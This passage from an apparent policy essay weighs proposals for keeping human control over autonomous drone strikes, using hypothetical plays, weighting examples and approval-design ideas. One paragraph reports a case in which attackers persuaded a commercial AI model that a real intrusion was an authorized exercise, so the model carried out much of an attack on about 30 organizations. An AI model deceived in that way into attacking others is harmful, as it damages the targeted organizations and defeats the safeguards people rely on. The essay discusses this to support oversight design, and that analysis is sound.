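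*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) also counts work done before launch toward human control, but sets a minimum. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the department to drop the phrase "in the loop" because a person asleep at the switch can qualify. He asks whether a pilot who calls plays for uncrewed wingmen is in the loop, and notes that nobody would say an offensive coordinator in football is in the play. He would replace the phrase with meaningful human control, which generally exists if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another.

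Under this test, an officer who clicks without understanding Play B, even a certified one, has no control over it. But DiNapoli rejects the requirement that a person be able to intervene, and he doesn't say how much testing is enough to make up for reduced supervision, so a government could argue that thorough testing makes up for a sleeping approver in Play C. He compares supervising a swarm to microwaving a bag of popcorn, where a person can't control each kernel but can stop the oven when the popcorn burns. In Play B, the sign that something has gone wrong may be a truck driver's death. Relying on tests also requires testers, and the Arms Control Association reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the operational test office by two-thirds.

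In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, sets firmer limits. He requires that operators know the situation, can follow the system's reasoning and can override it, and that accountability is clear. He also sets a strong presumption against weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. If the radio link fails, the drones should normally hold fire, except in contingencies that commanders have vetted beforehand and limited in time and area. Play B could meet these requirements with an attentive operator, but the presumption would weigh against Play C with nobody awake. The exceptions leave a loophole, though, because a contingency vetted before launch is itself a play approved in advance.

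### Putting the commander's limits into the software

Burak Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute begins with a machine that acts before anyone can intervene, leaving the commander responsible for the result without having made the decision. Oktenli proposes that a separate mechanism check whether each action is authorized. It would sit outside the AI, preferably tied to hardware the AI doesn't control, because an enemy can mislead the AI. In a case disclosed in November 2025, attackers convinced a commercial model that a real intrusion was an authorized exercise, and the model did most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations.

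Before a grave action, the system would wait a set time for authorization and abort if none came. The authority required would depend on the target. A drone could reposition by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit consent. In Play B, a drone that found a launcher beside the clinic would ask for consent and abort if nobody answered. In Play C, the system would block a strike near the camp if the approver were asleep, instead of letting it proceed.

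But the mechanism depends on data that identify the building as a clinic, and an old map would make it fail, just as the old record misled people at Minab. Oktenli also warns that steps that look harmless one by one can add up to serious harm, which a check on each strike would miss. The cap on strikes in the UN experts' draft would limit the total, and the drones could request consent to exceed it.

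Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that a final approval comes too late because the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every step the software takes. Their model sorts a machine's behavior by how fast it changes, from the mission's lasting purpose to quick reactions on the spot, and a weighting function sets how much influence each has.

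Few approvers could tell what a weight permits. Suppose software strikes a launcher whenever v − wd is above zero, where v is the launcher's value, w is the weight on each expected civilian death and d is the expected number of those deaths. With v = 10 and w = 2, it strikes whenever it expects fewer than five deaths. An approver who sees only "civilian weight: 2" accepts that trade-off without being told about it. The person who set the weights, perhaps years earlier, would have decided more than the approver.

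Written rules are easier to check. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose turning rules of engagement into clauses that software can test and a legal officer can review. An approver can understand a rule such as "no strike within 200 meters of a marked medical site" without knowing how the planner works. They leave the application to weapons to a later paper.

### A manual for surprising machines

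Pilots learn to treat unexpected behavior as a fault. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Major Greg Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A uncrewed wingman, points out that an AI agent may do something both unexpected and right. He wants a manual for commanding agents that applies across aircraft types and rates each task by how hard it is for the machine. For example, if one corner of a patrol area closes, a person adjusts the route, while an agent may start cutting the corner. Simulators would show how reliable the agent is at each task.

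The manual would also take into account how much attention the operator can spare. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter might manage one command every five minutes, or eight in a 40-minute play, which is too few to check 20 launchers one by one. The same play could therefore be acceptable when run from a ground station but too risky from a cockpit, a distinction the directive doesn't make.

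Search leaves target selection and weapon release out of the tasks he expects agents to take over, so his proposal suits Play A but does not support B or C. Applying it to strikes could do harm, because an operator who has learned that an agent's surprising moves may be clever could let an attack on a crane truck go ahead. When an aircraft turned the wrong way in his test flight, he took over and gave it a planned heading, but nobody can correct a missile that has already hit. He opposes putting such detail into Directive 3000.09, which he considers the wrong place for technical limits on parts of a system.

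The table compares the proposals with the four premises of the rubber-stamp argument: the approver sees only the planner's summary, plans arrive too fast, refusing has bad consequences, and the force treats approval as proof of judgment.

| Proposal | Planner's summary | Speed | Cost of refusing | Approval as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey: map cells | Problem returns if software drafts the map | Better where cells stay valid for long | No change | Better: each cell has an author and an expiry |
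| Deveraux: certified planning | Depends on what the staff examine | Better: work comes before launch | No change | Worse: planning counts as judgment |
| DiNapoli: human control | Approver must understand the system | Better: testing carries part of the load | No change | Better: an uninformed click fails |
| Bell: graduated autonomy | Operators must be able to follow the reasoning | Worse where each strike needs consent | No change | Better: requires a record of each engagement |
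| Oktenli: authority check | Depends on the check's own data | Better: no answer means no strike | Better: silence stops the strike | No change |
| Breaking Defense: encoded intent | Worse if nobody can read the weights | Better | No change | Responsibility moves to designers |
| Search: agent manual | Better: adds reliability figures | Better: counts attention | No change | No change |

### Designing the approval itself

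Only Oktenli's proposal makes refusing easier, and most of the others contain little about the moment of approval. Designers could improve approval at that moment in several ways, though the evidence comes from other settings.

Before the approval button works, the screen could show what the play is likely to hit, alongside recent images of the box. For Play B, the forecast would be about a 55% chance of striking at least one truck, using the invented error rate and traffic from earlier. Experiments on advice about targets support this design, since people kept their own answer more often when they had something to check. A separate team or program should produce the forecast, because one calculated by the planner will contain the planner's mistakes.

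Screens can also cause errors. DiNapoli recounts the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide, but civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

Approvals could expire and need renewal. A 48-hour play would need 72 renewals if each approval lasted 40 minutes, and 12 if each lasted four hours. Officers may soon click through renewals, as Yan's volunteers did when an AI assistant kept asking them for permission. Requiring officers to mark what has changed on a new image would make it harder to renew without looking.

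Approval could also lapse when conditions change, which would mean fewer interruptions. For Play C, the triggers might be people gathering in the box or more launchers than expected. The drones would hold fire until someone renewed the approval. This works only for changes that someone listed in advance and the drones can detect.

Rehearsal in simulation could test the approver as well as the play. Instructors could plant flaws in some plays, such as a clinic missing from the summary. An officer who usually catches 80% of flaws would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so three straight misses would be strong evidence that the officer isn't reading. Rehearsals should include failures, because the West Point cadets followed advice more readily when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

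A record of refusals, with reasons, would show whether the people asked to approve plans ever reject them. Commanders could make refusing easier by treating the record as evidence of care, or harder by using it to find obstructive officers, so people outside the chain of command should keep it. The Senate committee's framework would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. Those records would cover the machine's choices but not the plans that people rejected, although the bill's repository of near misses might include some of them.

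A second reviewer helps if the two people see different evidence. If each independently catches 60% of flawed plays, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If both read the same summary and miss the same flaws, they still catch 60%. Blycha and colleagues describe classes of engagement that require approval from every designated officer. This rule blocks more sound plays, since two officers who each independently refuse 5% of them would together block nearly 10%. For Play B, one reviewer could examine the images of the box and the other the software's errors, with neither knowing the other's answer.

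### What soldiers object to

The usual objection to these proposals is that they slow the decision. It is strongest for missile defense, where a pause of a few seconds can be fatal. Plays A and B are for hunting launchers, and the staff can do most of the extra work before take-off. Few of these writers, also, demand that a person direct every action. DiNapoli compares the person in control to a conductor, who doesn't have to play every instrument. Hepworth and colleagues, who find human control too confining, describe a commander's role as setting the intent, the roles and the constraints, and then monitoring progress, a duty that continues after approval.

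Lost links are a harder problem, because jamming can end any play that needs a link. Deveraux complains that the directive's rule on seeking new guidance already burdens units in such conditions. Carey's map keeps working under jamming, unlike Oktenli's wait for consent. The two could be combined, so that drones in Play B could attack without consent in cells the staff had recently checked but would need it everywhere else.

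The third complaint is that an enemy without such rules would gain an advantage. Bell replies that a race toward unrestrained autonomy would produce brittle weapons that are easy to fool. DiNapoli replies that the same argument would count against any rule in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. Neither reply shows that the disadvantage would be small, and the history Bell recounts suggests that burdensome rules don't last. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 tried to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships without warning. The United States had backed such rules, then broke them against Japan. Safeguards that rule out few shots, such as a risk forecast or a cap on strikes, are more likely to survive a major war than a requirement for separate consent for every launcher.

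### What critics of delegation object to

Some critics think better procedures would not solve the real problem. Ramos would object to machines making lethal decisions in close combat even with a certificate or map. DiNapoli reports that the Red Cross doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects its target.

DiNapoli gives an example that supports these proposals. An autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded city, waits until they turn into a quieter street, and fires. The strike kills some bystanders but is still lawful. No civilians would have been nearby one block later, and a person might have waited until then. Programmers could write a rule to wait when waiting has no downside, but someone would first have to think of that rule.

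Critics also fear that safeguards encourage more delegation by making it seem respectable. The Senate committee's framework, which requires supervision and a way to stop the weapon, is part of a bill that urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Bell describes how American officials approved drone strikes on unidentified people whose behavior matched a pattern. The Obama administration answered criticism with stricter standards, including near certainty that no civilians would die, and the Trump administration later relaxed some of the limits. A force could likewise win acceptance for using Play B for 40 minutes in an empty desert and later extend it to an inhabited valley.

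This objection is strongest against rules that give permission, such as Deveraux's, which lets a staff launch because it is certified. It is weaker against a cap on strikes or a hold near clinics, which only restrict what the drones may do. Insisting on a person "in the loop" can also be falsely reassuring. Carey quotes a British minister who said there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required".

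*Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends spreading control of swarms across many people. This guards against one person's careless approval, but it also lets everyone assume that someone else has checked. The Senate committee's text would write the directive's senior review into law, making it harder to relax quietly. The Arms Control Association's account of the text mentions no limit on how long a play may run or how large its box may be.
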